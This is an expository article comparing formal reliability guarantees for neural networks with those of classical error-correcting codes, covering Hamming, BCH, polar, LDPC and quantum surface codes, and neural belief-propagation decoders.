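# Formal reliability guarantees for learned components, compared with the guarantees of classical error-correcting codes

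## What a reliability guarantee says

A reliability guarantee is a statement, backed by a proof or a calculation, about when or how often a technical component can fail. Error-correcting codes have some of the oldest and most exact guarantees. Such a code adds redundant symbols to a message before transmission so that the receiver can correct errors caused by noise. Since Richard Hamming's work in the 1940s, engineers have been able to prove, before building anything, which errors the receiver will correct.

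Learned components are newer parts whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written rule. Most are neural networks. They recognise objects for self-driving cars, screen software for malware and recover messages from noisy signals. Developers usually support claims about their reliability with test results rather than proofs.

### Neural networks, decoders and controllers

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, called weights, adds the products and a constant, and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero when the sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts with nearly the smallest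 possible example, max(0, 2x + 1), which has one input x, weight 2 and constant 1. Working networks repeat these elements millions or billions of times.

A training algorithm sets the network's weights. It starts from arbitrary values, compares the network's outputs with the desired outputs on many examples, and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the difference. The trained network is a fixed function, so people can prove theorems about it, however large it is. One well-known theorem is that networks of this kind, with enough units, can approximate any continuous function. This is little help with reliability, because it shows only that good weights exist, and training may not find them.

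A decoder is an algorithm that recovers the sent message from a noisy received word. In the 3-bit repetition code, the sender transmits 000 for a 0 and 111 for a 1. If noise flips the middle bit of 111, the receiver gets 101, and a decoder that takes the majority correctly outputs 1. A tiny neural network can compute this majority. Let s be the sum of the three received bits. One ReLU unit computes max(0, s − 1), another computes max(0, s − 2), and the output is the first minus the second, which is 0 when s is 0 or 1 and 1 when s is 2 or 3. These weights were chosen by hand. Training only on noisy codewords would produce different weights, which might not compute the same function.

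Practical codes are far longer, and researchers have tried many network designs on them. *Beam Search for Error-Correcting Codes via Conditional Diffusion* (2026) lists several, including networks that learn the message weights of an older iterative algorithm, transformers that keep the structure of the code's parity checks, and diffusion models that remove the noise step by step.

A controller is an algorithm that chooses a physical system's next action from its measured state. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature and switches the heater on or off. Unlike a decoder, a controller changes what it will measure next, so a small error can lead to a larger one. A neural network may choose the action itself or only interpret the sensor readings. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) considers the second design, in which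 a machine-learning algorithm passes its output to a control algorithm that selects and initiates the action.

### The five items of a guarantee

A complete guarantee specifies the object, the inputs covered, the property guaranteed, the strength of the guarantee, and the assumptions about the world. If any of these is missing, a reader can easily mistake a true statement for a much stronger one.

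Identifying the object of a guarantee is often harder than it sounds. The decoder above is a formula, but a radio runs a program on a chip that rounds its numbers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the usual pipeline, in which engineers represent the trained network in an exchange format called ONNX and pass it to a verification tool. The proof is then about the network in that file. *TorchLean* (2026) presents a framework for writing, running and verifying networks inside the proof assistant Lean 4 (software that checks mathematical proofs mechanically). Its starting point is the complaint that certification often doesn't cover the workflow engineers actually run. The object can also include too little of the system. In the medical template, the argument for the control algorithm assumes that the machine-learning results are correct, so it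 protects a patient only if somebody has justified those results separately.

The inputs and the property form the specification, which is the exact statement to be proved. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines it as a pair of conditions, Φ on the input and Ψ on the output. Verifying a network N means determining whether Ψ(N(x)) holds for every x that satisfies Φ(x). A verification tool returns either "true" or a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies Φ but whose output violates Ψ. In the repetition code, when the sent bit is 1, Φ could admit the words 111, 110, 101 and 011, and Ψ would require the output 1.

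Decoding has a right answer, which the sender knows, but for most tasks given to neural networks, nobody can write the right answer down as a formula. No mathematical definition of "this image contains a cat" exists to prove a network against, so Albarghouthi calls full correctness an unrealistic goal. Partial properties can still be proved. Robustness means that small changes to the input do not change the output. A safety property rules out bad states or actions, for example by requiring an aircraft's collision-avoidance network to turn right when an intruder approaches from the left. Proving a partial property does not show that the network's answers are right, since a network that outputs "cat" for every image is perfectly robust.

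*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) separates an abstract guarantee, which holds for a model and its data, from an operational guarantee, which holds for a real system in its real environment. The abstract guarantee yields the operational one only if the assumptions hold. Li et al. reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance, and extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions. Of the labels they assigned to the assumptions, 53.8% were for the mathematical model and 8.5% for sensing and perception. Explicit assumptions about the neural network itself were rare, even where networks were common in the implementation. The labelling was manual, and Li et al. note that perception is sometimes included in a broader modelling assumption, so the 8.5% may be an undercount. Such hidden assumptions are hard to test, and when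 a guarantee that depends on them fails in use, it is hard to tell whether the network caused the failure.

### Three strengths, on one small decoder

The remaining item is strength. A worst-case guarantee is true for every input in a named set. For the small network, the guarantee could be that the output equals the sent bit, whichever bit the sender transmits, as long as the channel flips at most one bit. Each of the two codewords can then arrive in four forms, so anyone can prove the guarantee by running the network on all eight received words. If 000 arrives as 110, the network outputs 1, which is the wrong bit, but the guarantee is still true because it doesn't cover two flips.

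A distributional guarantee bounds the probability of failure when inputs follow a stated distribution. The worst-case guarantee does not give this probability. For a decoder, the distribution comes from a channel model, the assumed probability law of the noise. Suppose each bit in a three-bit repetition code flips independently with probability p. The majority is wrong when two or three bits flip, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. With p = 0.01 this is 0.000298, or about 3 failures in 10,000, compared with 100 in 10,000 for a single bit without the code.

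The same idea works in principle for components in general. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, add up the probabilities of all the inputs on which a network's answer is wrong. They call the probability distribution of the inputs the operational profile. They note that the sum equals a measure in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, the expected probability of failure on a random demand. The sum has sixteen terms for the repetition code, one for each pair of sent bit and received word, but nobody can write down the operational profile for a car's camera.

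A statistical guarantee is a bound on the failure probability, inferred from samples, that holds with a stated confidence. Suppose that a tester does not know p and cannot look inside the decoder. She sends 10,000 random bits through the real channel and finds three wrong outputs. A standard binomial calculation then gives, with 95% confidence, an upper bound of 0.0008 on the failure probability. The 95% confidence means that if many testers followed the same procedure, at least 95% of them would get a true bound. This calculation requires no theory of the noise, but the test words must be independent draws from the same distribution as the words in later use.

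These statements can differ widely for a slightly faulty decoder. Suppose training has gone well except that the network outputs 0 for the received word 110. That single counterexample makes the worst-case guarantee false. Yet at p = 0.01 the failure probability is about 0.005, and a test on 100 random words would show no failures about 60% of the time. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a workshop supported by the US National Science Foundation, makes the general point that probabilistic guarantees can miss rare events.

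Worst-case guarantees avoid that problem, but the workshop participants found them hard to get, because the methods scale badly and need assumptions about the environment. For example, checking every input is feasible for the small decoder, which has only eight possible three-bit received words, but there are about 10³⁰ words of a hundred bits. If the receiver passes on measured voltages instead of bits, the inputs form a continuum, and checking them one by one is impossible at any length.

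Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a component meets in use and those assumed or sampled for the guarantee. If the channel gets worse and p rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the majority decoder fails with probability 0.028, more than ninety times as often as before. A shift can also leave the average noise unchanged. For example, interference might flip all three bits of one codeword in a hundred. Each bit still flips 1% of the time, but the decoder now fails on one word in a hundred instead of 3 in 10,000. The formula, though correct, no longer applies because the flips are no longer independent. The worst-case guarantee still holds, but it never covered words with three flips.

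Li and colleagues use "no distribution shift" as their example of an assumption that links a proof to a deployed system. It is a proper assumption in their sense because it can be false and statistical tests can sometimes show that it is. The component's mathematics does not guarantee that the assumption holds.

### What "certified" can mean

"Certified" can refer to a proof, a measured score or an official approval, and it can be hard to tell which from a headline. In the verification literature it refers to a proof, so when a tool returns "true", it has proved that the network satisfies its specification.

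The measured sense appears in a Google DeepMind announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), which reports that coordinators of the International Mathematical Olympiad "graded and certified" the model's answers. The model solved five of six problems and earned 35 of 42 points. According to the announcement, the review did not extend to validating the system or the underlying model, so the certification covers only the answers. The six problems were not random draws from a fixed pool, but even if they had been, one failure in six would only support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below 58%.

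The official sense of certification is legal. The European Union's civil aviation regulation defines it as recognition, based on an appropriate assessment, that a product, part, person or organisation complies with the applicable requirements. This recognition is a decision by an authority rather than a theorem, though it may draw on proofs, tests and other evidence. For AI-based systems, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, asks for evidence of safe function within a declared operational domain. A network can therefore have a certificate in the mathematical sense and still be far from approval.

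### Why codes are a useful yardstick

Learned components and error-correcting codes are comparable because both handle noisy inputs and may have to reach failure rates too low to observe easily. A communication link may have to carry a trillion bits with less than one expected error, and an aircraft controller may have to run for millions of hours without a dangerous action.

The designer of a code states the noise model first and then builds the redundancy to suit it. If bits flip independently with probability 0.01, sending each bit three times gives a failure probability of about 3 in 10,000, sending it five times gives about 1 in 100,000, and sending it seven times gives about 3 in 10 million. The designer can calculate these probabilities before any hardware exists. Better codes achieve the same reliability with fewer transmitted bits per message bit, down to a limit set by the channel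 capacity.

Engineers train a learned component on collected examples and then look for something they can prove about it. Bensalem and colleagues quote the slogan "data is the new specification" and argue that conventional software and hardware can reach ultra-high reliability because they have specifications, while machine-learning models are unlikely to do so because they lack them. They expect statistical guarantees to be achievable instead. Their 2023 argument is not an impossibility proof, and it applies much more strongly to some components than to others. A neural decoder has a stated channel model and a known right answer, as does the classical decoder it replaces. A neural controller usually comes with approximate equations for the machine it steers, but a language model that answers open questions has neither such equations nor a known right answer.

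The main questions are for which learned components all five items can be specified, how close the provable failure rates come to those of a good code, and how much computation or data the proof requires or how much performance must be sacrificed for it.

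## How classical codes and decoders get their guarantees

The oldest guarantee in coding theory is worst-case and needs no probabilities. It depends on the code's minimum distance d, the smallest number of positions in which two codewords differ. A receiver can correct every pattern of up to t = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ flipped bits, where the brackets mean rounding down.

### Minimum distance and disjoint balls

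The proof uses the "ball" around each codeword, which contains every word within t bit flips of it. If a word lay in the balls of two codewords, at most t flips would turn the first codeword into that word, and at most t more would turn that word into the second codeword. The two codewords would then differ in at most 2t positions. But 2t is at most d − 1, and any two codewords differ in at least d positions, so the balls cannot overlap. If the channel flips at most t bits, the received word therefore lies in the ball of the sent codeword and in no other. A bounded-distance decoder outputs the centre of that ball, so it always recovers the sent codeword in this case.

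Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) describes a small code by Hamming that carries four message bits in seven transmitted bits. The message bits go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The sender chooses bit 4 to make the sum of bits 4, 5, 6 and 7 even, bit 2 to do the same for bits 2, 3, 6 and 7, and bit 1 for bits 1, 3, 5 and 7. The message 1011 becomes 0110011. If noise flips bit 6, the receiver gets 0110001. The receiver recomputes the three sums in the same order and writes 1 for an odd sum and 0 for an even one. The result, 110, is 6 in binary, so the receiver flips bit 6 back. These three digits are called the syndrome, and they would be the same for any other message with bit 6 flipped.

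Each of the seven positions produces a different nonzero syndrome, so one or two flips can never leave all three sums even. Two codewords therefore differ in at least three positions, which gives d = 3 and t = 1. A failure probability follows once there is a channel model. On the binary symmetric channel, where each bit flips independently with probability p, the decoder fails exactly when two or more of the seven bits flip:

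1 − (1 − p)⁷ − 7p(1 − p)⁶

At p = 0.01 this probability is about 0.0020, while four unprotected bits would contain an error with probability 0.039. The calculation is exact because the 16 balls, with eight words each, fill the whole space of 128 seven-bit words. A word with two flips always lies in a wrong ball, so the decoder outputs a wrong codeword without warning.

For larger codes, nobody can find d by comparing all the codewords, so the proof has to come from the construction. BCH codes, named after Bose, Ray-Chaudhuri and Hocquenghem, are a standard example. They treat the bits of a codeword as the coefficients of a polynomial over a finite field (a finite number system that follows the usual rules of arithmetic). The BCH (63,45) code, with 45 message bits in 63, requires every codeword polynomial to have six consecutive powers of one field element as roots. If a nonzero codeword had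 six or fewer ones, these conditions would give a system of linear equations with a nonzero determinant. The only solution would be zero, contradicting the assumption that the codeword is nonzero. Every nonzero codeword therefore has at least seven ones. The difference of two codewords is also a codeword, so d is at least 7 and t = 3.

At p = 0.001, the probability of four or more flips among 63 bits is about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. Calculating this takes seconds, while a tester would have to send nearly two million blocks to expect one failure. The balls of this code fill only 16% of the space. When a received word lies outside all of them, a bounded-distance decoder reports a failure instead of returning a codeword, and the receiver can request the block again.

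### Shannon's theorem and bounds at finite length

Every pattern of four flips counts as a failure of the BCH code under the ball argument. A maximum-likelihood decoder would correct some of these patterns, since on the binary symmetric channel it picks the codeword closest to the received word, however far away that is. Accounting for these corrections requires averaging over the noise, so the resulting guarantees are distributional.

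Shannon's theorem is the most famous of these guarantees. Every channel has a capacity C, which for the binary symmetric channel with flip probability p is 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) message bits per transmitted bit, or 0.919 at p = 0.01. For any rate R below C, there are codes with a failure probability as small as desired, if the blocks are long enough. No code can achieve this at a rate above C.

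Shannon proves that good codes exist without constructing one. He chooses the codewords at random and averages the failure probability over all the choices. In a block of n bits at p = 0.01, the noise almost always takes one of about 2^(0.081n) typical patterns, so a received word has about that many plausible origins among the 2ⁿ possible words. A randomly chosen wrong codeword is one of them with probability about 2^(−0.919n). There are 2^(Rn) codewords, so the chance that any wrong one is plausible is at most about 2^(−(0.919 − R)n), which vanishes as n grows if R < 0.919. Since the average failure probability is tiny, at least one code must have a failure probability that small. Nearly all the codes are good, because if the average is ε, at most a fraction √ε of them can have a failure probability above √ε. Shannon conceded that building a code this way is generally impractical, and that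 apart from trivial and limiting cases nobody had an explicit series of codes approaching the ideal.

The step from one wrong codeword to all of them uses the union bound, which states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. The bound also applies to specific codes, such as the Hamming code, which has seven codewords at distance 3 from the sent one, seven at distance 4 and one at distance 7. A codeword at distance w from the sent one can be at least as close to the received word only if at least half of the w positions where the two codewords differ are flipped. Adding up the fifteen probabilities at p = 0.01 gives 0.0062, about three times the true error probability of 0.0020, because the sum counts each pattern of two flips three times. The bound gets looser as the noise increases.

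Engineers need to know what is possible at a given length, which a limit theorem cannot tell them. Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú (2010), in *Channel Coding Rate in the Finite Blocklength Regime*, derived bounds for a fixed block length n and failure probability ε. Their random-coding union bound proves that a good enough code exists. For the binary symmetric channel, it says that some code with M codewords and a maximum-likelihood decoder fails with probability at most

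Σₜ P(t flips) · min{1, (M − 1) · Vₜ / 2ⁿ}

where Vₜ is the number of words within t flips of a given word. The factor after P(t flips) is the union bound over the wrong codewords, cut off at 1 because no probability is larger. Their converse bounds work in the other direction and show that no code of that length can carry more messages at that failure probability, whatever its decoder.

The two kinds of bound are close even for blocks as short as 100 bits. Polyanskiy and colleagues approximate the best rate as C − √(V/n) · Q⁻¹(ε), where the dispersion V measures how variable the channel is and Q⁻¹ is the inverse of the upper tail of the bell curve. At p = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the formula gives a rate of 0.72 for blocks of 100 bits, 0.85 for 1,000 and 0.90 for 10,000, compared with a capacity of 0.92.

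An explicit construction can have a lower proven error bound than an existence proof by averaging provides. With the parameters of the BCH code above (63 bits, 45 of them message bits, p = 0.001), the random-coding sum gives a bound of 3.9 × 10⁻⁵. The simple ball argument gives 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ for the BCH code, almost seventy times lower. Random short codes often contain two codewords that are very close together or even identical, which the algebra of the BCH code rules out.

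### Polar codes

Minimum distance can be used to prove guarantees for explicit codes with fast decoders, but these guarantees usually hold only far from capacity. Shannon's argument shows that codes can reach capacity, but it doesn't provide an explicit code or a usable decoder. *Channel polarization* (Arıkan, 2008) combines explicit construction and fast decoding with a proof of reaching capacity. Its polar codes provably reach capacity on symmetric binary-input channels that treat each bit independently, and encoding and decoding a block of N bits takes on the order of N log N steps.

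The construction repeats one operation. To send two bits u₁ and u₂, the sender transmits u₁ ⊕ u₂ and u₂, where ⊕ is addition with 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. On the binary erasure channel, each transmitted bit is erased with probability ε and otherwise arrives intact. The receiver decodes u₁ first, which requires both transmitted bits, so it loses u₁ with probability 1 − (1 − ε)² = 2ε − ε². Once it knows u₁, it can recover u₂ from either transmitted bit, so it loses u₂ only with probability ε². The operation therefore makes u₁ less reliable than a bit sent directly, and u₂ more reliable.

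With ε = 0.5, the two probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Applying the operation again doubles the length to four. The 0.75 splits into 0.9375 and 0.5625, and the 0.25 splits into 0.4375 and 0.0625. As the length grows, nearly all the probabilities move towards 0 or 1, and the share near 0 approaches the capacity of the channel. The designer puts message bits in the positions with probabilities near 0 and freezes the others at values the receiver has in advance.

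For general channels Arıkan replaces the erasure probability with the Bhattacharyya parameter. For a channel that outputs y with probability W(y|0) when the sender transmits 0 and W(y|1) when the sender transmits 1, it is

Z = Σ_y √(W(y|0) · W(y|1))

The Bhattacharyya parameter Z is an upper bound on the probability of a wrong maximum-likelihood decision about one bit, and on the erasure channel it equals the erasure probability. The successive cancellation decoder decides the bits in order, treating its earlier decisions as correct. Arıkan proved that the decoder's block error rate, averaged over the choice of frozen values, is at most the sum of the Z values over the message positions. On symmetric channels, the bound holds for every choice of frozen values.

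An early mistake can corrupt later decisions, so the proof looks only at the first mistake. If a block fails, there is a first wrong decision at some position i. All the earlier decisions were right, so a decoder given the true earlier bits would have made the same mistake at i. The probability of that is at most Z for position i, and by the union bound, the probability that the block fails is at most the sum of these Z values. The argument depends more on the order of the decisions than on how the decoder makes them, and *A Framework for Learning and Reliability Certification in Neural Polar Decoding* (Zhu, Xu and You, 2026) reuses it for neural decoders.

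In a code of length four with one message bit, the bit goes in the last position and the bound is 0.0625. The codewords are 0000 and 1111, so the receiver loses the bit only if the channel erases all four symbols, which has probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. Adding a message bit in the third position raises the bound to 0.4375 + 0.0625 = 0.5. The true probability of losing at least one of the two bits is 0.4375, because any erasure pattern that loses the fourth bit also loses the third. A code this short is useless in practice, but the same calculation works at length 1,024, and it gives a bound for the exact code and decoder that the engineer will build.

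Arıkan also proved that the block error rate at any fixed rate below capacity falls at least as fast as N^(−1/4), up to a constant. *On the Rate of Channel Polarization* (Arıkan, 2008) improved this to 2^(−N^β) for any β below 1/2, once N is large enough. Neither result gives a numerical bound at a given length, so the sum of Z values is the useful guarantee for design. Arıkan computed this sum for erasure probability 0.5 at lengths up to about a million and concluded that polarization was too slow for this decoder to be practical near capacity.

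The recursion is exact only for the erasure channel. On other channels, 2Z − Z² is an upper bound on the worse value, so the same short calculation gives a valid but looser guarantee. Mori (2009), in *Performance and Construction of Polar Codes on Symmetric Binary-Input Memoryless Channels*, found a construction method that works for all such channels, and the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the length.

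### Density evolution for long codes

Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which Robert Gallager invented in the early 1960s, are among the most widely used modern codes. Each parity check covers only a few bits. The usual decoder, belief propagation, passes messages between bits and checks. Each message estimates a bit's value using information from sources other than the message's recipient. Thomas Richardson and Rüdiger Urbanke developed density evolution around 2001 to predict when this decoder succeeds.

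The erasure channel again shows how it works. Let every bit belong to three checks and every check cover six bits, which gives a rate of one half. Let x be the probability that a message from a bit to a check is still blank. A check can tell a bit its value only if the messages from the other five bits are all known, which has probability (1 − x)⁵. A bit's next message to a check is blank if the channel erased the bit and neither of its other two checks could help. So after one round

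x_new = ε · [1 − (1 − x)⁵]²

Starting from x = ε = 0.40, the values fall to 0.34, 0.31, 0.28 and eventually zero, so decoding succeeds. With ε = 0.45, the values level off near 0.36 and decoding fails. The threshold between success and failure is about 0.429, whereas an ideal code of the same rate could tolerate erasure probabilities up to 0.5. On other channels, a message is a degree of belief rather than a known or blank value, and the method tracks the whole probability distribution, or density, of the messages.

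The calculation multiplies probabilities, so it assumes that the messages arriving at a bit are independent. They are independent as long as the bits and checks around that bit are connected without loops. In this code, a bit has 15 neighbours one step away and 150 more two steps away. A code of length 100 does not have that many bits, so loops appear within two rounds. For any fixed number of rounds, the share of bits with loop-free surroundings approaches one as the code gets longer, and almost every randomly chosen code of this type then behaves as predicted. This theorem covers most codes of a family in the limit of infinite length, so it does not bound the block error rate of one particular code with 1,000 bits.

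### Quantum codes and the threshold theorem

Quantum computers need error correction much more urgently than radios do, because their basic units, qubits, fail often. Noise can cause a bit flip (X), a phase flip (Z) or both (Y). A quantum code spreads one protected qubit, the logical qubit, over many physical qubits. Reading the physical qubits directly would destroy the stored data, so the machine measures only parity checks on them, called stabilizers. A classical computer then works out the likely errors from the results.

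The central guarantee is the threshold theorem. As *Error Mitigation of Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits with Soft Information* (2025) summarises it, the logical error rate decreases exponentially with the code distance as long as physical error rates stay below a threshold that depends on the code. The theorem makes large quantum computers possible in principle, and the value of the threshold determines whether they can be built with real hardware.

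The surface code is the leading candidate for quantum error correction. It arranges the qubits on a flat grid, and each check involves at most four neighbouring qubits. A chain of errors triggers checks only at its two ends, so the matching decoder pairs up the triggered checks, or connects them to the edge of the grid, by paths of the smallest total weight. Check measurements can be wrong, so the machine repeats them, and the decoder looks for paths through a three-dimensional lattice, with two dimensions of space and one of time. *Performance of Planar XYZ and XZZX Codes* (2026) gives the standard justification for the weights. If errors are independent and each path segment has a weight derived from the logarithm of its error probability, the minimum-weight matching is the most probable set of errors consistent with the syndrome. A computer can find this matching in polynomial time.

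Fowler (2012), in *Proof of finite surface code threshold for matching*, proved a threshold for this decoder with realistic hardware operations. His proof gives every segment the same weight and resembles the ball argument. The decoder can fail only if some path of m segments from one side of the lattice to the other contains errors on at least half of its segments, because otherwise a cheaper matching would exist. He then counts the paths. In a lattice with n points along each side, a path has at most 3n² starting points and at most 11 directions at each later step, which makes no more than 3n² · 11^(m−1) paths. If each segment has an error with probability at most q, the chance of errors on at least half of a given path is at most 2^m · q^(m/2). Adding up all lengths from n + 1 gives

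(3n²/11) · (22√q)^(n+1) / (1 − 22√q)

This goes to zero as n grows whenever q is below 1/484. In the circuits Fowler considered, q is less than 2.8 times the error rate p of the individual operations, so the threshold is at least p = 7.4 × 10⁻⁴. Earlier proofs for the surface code gave thresholds of only 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, with less realistic assumptions about the measurements.

An error rate below the threshold does not guarantee a useful bound at a given lattice size. With p = 10⁻⁴ and n = 25, Fowler's formula gives a logical error probability below 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. With p = 5 × 10⁻⁴, still below the threshold, the same formula gives 6.1, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. The lattice has to grow to n = 100 for the bound to fall to 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. The actual decoder may do far better, since the count behind the formula includes many impossible paths.

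Simulations suggest that the surface code's threshold is higher than the proven value. *The random coupled-plaquette gauge model and the surface code under circuit-level noise* (2024) puts the reported threshold near 1% for circuit-level noise, in which every operation can fail. This is about thirteen times the value Fowler proved. The gap is smaller for colour codes, a related family. Assuming perfect check measurements, *Graphical algorithms and threshold error rates for the 2d colour code* (2009) derived a threshold of at least 6.25% from a counting argument, and its simulations indicated up to 13.3%. Theorists are still refining the proofs, and *Composable Quantum Fault-Tolerance* (2025) includes a new threshold theorem for the surface code with a matching decoder.

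Matching is also not the best possible decoder. Different sets of physical errors can have the same effect on the logical qubit, and an optimal decoder would add up their probabilities instead of picking the single likeliest set. Standard matching also handles X and Z errors separately. Krastanov and Jiang (2017) point out in *Deep Neural Network Probabilistic Decoder for Stabilizer Codes* that this discards information in a common noise model, where a third of the errors are Y errors, which are X and Z errors on the same qubit.

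### Where the proofs stop

Several of the strongest bounds above concern maximum-likelihood decoding, which is impractical for most long codes. *Certified Adaptive List Decoding for Error-Correcting Codes* (Hwang, Won and Hwang, 2026) cites a 1978 result by Elwyn Berlekamp and colleagues that the problem is NP-hard for general linear codes. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no algorithm solves it for every code in time polynomial in the code's length. Krastanov and Jiang state that the problem is also NP-hard for general quantum stabilizer codes. Alexander Vardy proved in 1997 that even the minimum distance of an arbitrary code is hard to compute, so an engineer may not be able to determine t for a randomly constructed LDPC code.

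NP-hardness is a worst-case result over codes, and particular codes can be easy to decode. For the Hamming code, the syndrome rule is maximum-likelihood decoding. For the BCH (63,45) code, a table with one entry for each of the 262,144 syndromes is enough. But for a code with 64 message bits in a 128-bit codeword, the list of codewords and the table of syndromes each have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ entries. Checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Hwang and colleagues use linear-programming and distance arguments to prove, for many individual received words, that a candidate is the most likely codeword.

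The practical alternative for LDPC codes is belief propagation, but on short codes its failures can have little to do with the code's distance. A simplified decoder shows why. Suppose each bit belongs to three checks, and the decoder flips a bit only if most of its checks fail. Suppose also that three bits are wrong and each pair of them shares a different check. Each shared check passes because it contains two wrong bits, which keep its sum even. Each wrong bit then has two passing checks and one failing check, so the decoder doesn't flip it. If no other bit belongs to two of the failing checks, the decoder flips nothing and the three errors remain. This can happen even in a code with a minimum distance of 20, which is enough for a bounded-distance decoder to correct any nine errors.

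Coding theorists call such a group of bits a trapping set. Belief propagation uses graded messages instead of votes, but loops in the code still let wrong bits reinforce one another. Trapping sets cause an error floor. As the channel improves, the block error rate drops steeply and then flattens, because the remaining failures come from a few small trapping sets that even light noise can trigger.

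For most codes in use, engineers estimate the error floor by simulation. Counting a hundred failures directly at a block error rate of 10⁻¹² takes about 10¹⁴ blocks, or three years at a million blocks per second. Engineers therefore search for small trapping sets, simulate noise concentrated on those sets, and correct the result for how rare such noise is. The estimate is too low if the search misses a harmful set. Reliability claims for a classical LDPC decoder at very low error rates may thus rest on the same kind of evidence as those for a learned component, which is simulation and an argument about which failures matter.

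Even when the proof is complete, every failure probability depends on the channel model, as it did for the repetition code. The choice of code can depend on it too. Arıkan describes polar codes as channel-specific designs, since the good positions on one channel may not be good on another. Almost all the calculations above also assume that errors are independent.

Engineers can sometimes make the assumption less important. An interleaver mixes the bits of several codewords before transmission. If it sends the first bit of each of 20 BCH codewords, then the second bit of each, and so on, a burst that flips 60 consecutive bits causes exactly three errors in every codeword, and the decoder corrects them all. This is again a worst-case guarantee, and it holds for any burst of up to 60 bits if there are no other errors in the same blocks. How often longer bursts occur depends on the physical link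 and can't be determined from the code.

The choice of model is less settled for quantum hardware. According to *Machine Learning Optimal Quantum Error Correction Thresholds* (2026), researchers have no universal model of circuit-level noise, and the threshold depends strongly on the model's details, so thresholds from different papers are hard to compare. Fowler proved the 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ figure for one set of circuits and error probabilities, and a machine whose errors spread differently would need its own calculation.

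## Neural decoders: what is proved and what is only measured

Replacing a classical decoder with a trained network leaves the code unchanged, so theorems about the code, such as those on its minimum distance, still hold. Theorems about the decoder carry over only if the network has the property the proof relies on. For example, the proof that a code with minimum distance d can correct any pattern of fewer than d/2 errors requires a decoder that always returns the codeword within d/2 of the received word when there is one. Ordinary training does not guarantee that a network will do this.

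### Belief propagation with trained weights

Eliya Nachmani and co-authors introduced neural belief propagation in 2016. It keeps the message passing of the usual LDPC decoder and adds trainable weights. Each message is a log-likelihood ratio (LLR), the logarithm of the probability that a bit is 0 divided by the probability that it is 1. The sign gives the likelier value and the size gives the confidence. In the notation of Tasdighi and Yousefi (2025), in *Adaptive Learned Belief Propagation for Decoding Error-Correcting Codes*, slightly simplified, bit v and check c exchange these messages:

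L(v→c) = α(v) · L(v) + Σ β(c′,v) · L(c′→v)

L(c→v) = 2 artanh ∏ tanh(½ · γ(v′,c) · L(v′→c))

L(v) is the LLR from the channel. The sum runs over the other checks c′ on bit v, and the product runs over the other bits v′ in check c. Training sets the weights α, β and γ, and if they all equal 1, the formulas describe ordinary belief propagation. Each iteration becomes two layers of a network. After every iteration, the decoder adds up the evidence about each bit, sets the bit's value from the sign of the total, and stops if all the parity checks pass.

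Weights can help because loops in the code's graph make the decoder count the same evidence more than once, which leaves it overconfident. Simpler approximations of the exact decoding formula have a similar effect. Suppose a check covers three bits and two of them send the messages 2 and −3. The exact formula gives the third bit −1.7. The popular min-sum approximation multiplies the signs and takes the smaller magnitude, which gives −2, and a weight of 0.85 would correct this. For one code with 3,224 bits, Tasdighi and Yousefi found that the average trained weight fell from 0.84 in the second iteration to 0.63 in the fourth.

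On a channel that treats 0 and 1 alike, the decoder makes its mistakes in the same positions whichever codeword is sent, provided the noise is the same. Training preserves this symmetry because the weights only multiply messages. If the sender transmits another codeword instead of the all-zero word, the channel LLRs change sign wherever that codeword has a 1. Each check covers an even number of ones, so the product it sends to bit v, taken over its other bits, contains an odd number of sign changes if v is 1 and an even number if v is 0. The message to v therefore changes sign exactly when v is 1, and so does the weighted sum that v sends onwards. This holds in every iteration. Developers can therefore train and test on noisy copies of the all-zero word alone, and the measured error rate applies to every codeword.

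The receiver can still run parity checks on the output. An output that fails any check is wrong, but one that passes them all may still be the wrong codeword.

The design of a neural decoder does not guarantee that it will correct every pattern of up to t errors. Belief propagation does not provide this guarantee, because of trapping sets, and training does not add it, because the average loss hardly changes if the decoder fails on one rare pattern. For a short code, an engineer could establish the guarantee by testing every pattern. The BCH (63,45) code has t = 3, and there are 41,728 patterns of at most three flips. If the decoder receives plain bits, the symmetry makes it enough to test each pattern once on the all-zero word. A BCH code of length 1,023 with t = 10 has more than 10²³ patterns, which is too many to test.

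### Choosing the weights for each received word

Tasdighi and Yousefi also let the weights vary from one received word to the next. Their parallel decoder runs several copies with different weights and keeps the output that fails the fewest parity checks. Their two-stage decoder sets the weights with a small convolutional network. The parallel version keeps the symmetry because the pattern of failed checks depends only on the errors. The two-stage version may lose it because its network takes the signed LLRs as input and can assign different weights to different codewords under the same noise.

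The two-stage decoder's gains were limited. On the 3,224-bit code, its bit error rate at one signal strength was about a tenth of that of a decoder with fixed trained weights. Because error rates fall so steeply in this range, the gain in signal power was just over 0.1 decibels at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁶, or about 2% less power. The two-stage decoder used about 14,000 multiplications per iteration instead of 26,000. On a 63-bit BCH code, it had half the error rate of a simpler learned decoder but needed nearly twice as many multiplications.

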